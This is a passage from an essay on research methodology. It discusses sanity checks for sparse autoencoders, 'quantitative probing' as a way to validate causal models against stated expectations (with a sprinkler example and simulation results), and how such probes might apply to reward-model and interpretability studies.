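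Randomness in the autoencoder itself can go unnoticed too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in this data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

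Publishing the rating scale and checking it against human raters would not have exposed these problems. A person who read the examples for "small" would probably have approved the description. To expose them, researchers had to run the same procedure where there was nothing to find, as with the null comparisons for probes.

### Writing down expectations as numbers

Researchers who use expectations can at least state them precisely enough that a model could fail to meet them. *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2023) presents a way to do this for causal models built from observational data. Before building the model, researchers write down the size or direction of several effects they already know something about. The model then has to reproduce these effects, called probes, before anyone relies on its estimate of the effect they want to study.

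In one example, the unknown is how much a garden sprinkler increases the chance of a slippery lawn. The two probes are that the sprinkler makes the lawn wetter and that a wet lawn is more slippery.

| | Correct model | Model with reversed arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler's effect on wetness (should be above 0) | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wetness's effect on slipperiness (should be above 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sprinkler's effect on slipperiness (unknown) | 0.52 | 0 |

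The second model fails a probe, so researchers shouldn't trust its claim that the sprinkler has no effect on slipperiness.

Grünbaum and colleagues deliberately don't test the unknown effect against an expectation. If researchers knew the effect well enough to judge the model by it, they wouldn't need the model. This is also a good objection to Reber's fifth step, because people who accept a causal model only when all its relations match their expectations can't learn anything surprising from it.

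In 1,386 simulations with seven variables each, models that reproduced more probes also estimated the unknown effect more accurately on average. But 15 models reproduced every probe and still missed the unknown effect by at least 0.2. Many of these failures occurred because the probes concerned variables unconnected to the unknown effect. Only four occurred in the 656 simulations where all the variables were connected. In one of the four, the model's estimate of 0 for a probe with a true value of 0.07 passed because the simulation allowed errors of up to 0.1.

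These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation took the probes' values from the true system and so left out the mistakes that real experts sometimes make.

Researchers who revise a model after it fails can't use the same probes to validate the new version, because they may have fitted it to those probes. Grünbaum and colleagues suggest dividing the probes into two sets, one to use while improving the model and one to hold back until it is finished. They didn't simulate this, since they saw no clear way to automate the revisions.

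The vowel test in RATE is similar to a probe, because Reber and colleagues expected an effect near zero and checked whether the method found it. A team studying how politeness affects a reward model could also predict that typos lower the score and that a correct answer to a sum scores higher than a wrong one. The team could use the typo prediction while developing its method and save the sum prediction for the end.

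### Whether a fixed expectation is still subjective

An expectation that researchers write down in advance is still subjective in the sense that someone chose it. In the sprinkler example, though, it isn't subjective in the more damaging sense that nothing could show the researchers wrong. The reversed model fails because 0 is not above 0, even if its author finds the arrows convincing. A reader who thinks the probes were too easy can add harder ones and rerun the test.

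A written expectation can still be too weak to test a model. Every effect in the sprinkler example has to lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that checked only for this could never fail. Researchers can also respond to a failure by changing the expectation instead of the model. Sometimes they should, for instance if they stated a direct effect when they meant the total effect. But readers can judge whether the change was justified only if researchers publish both the original expectation and the new one.

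The harder problem is the source of the expectations. People know from experience that sprinklers wet lawns, independently of any causal model. They also know enough about texts and answers to write good probes for how a change in wording should affect a reward model. They know much less about what a network's activations should represent. A researcher who had written in advance that the Othello network must represent black and white pieces would have had a precise, public expectation that counted against the better explanation. For a network's internal variables, expectations are therefore safer as hypotheses to test with interventions than as standards for accepting a model.
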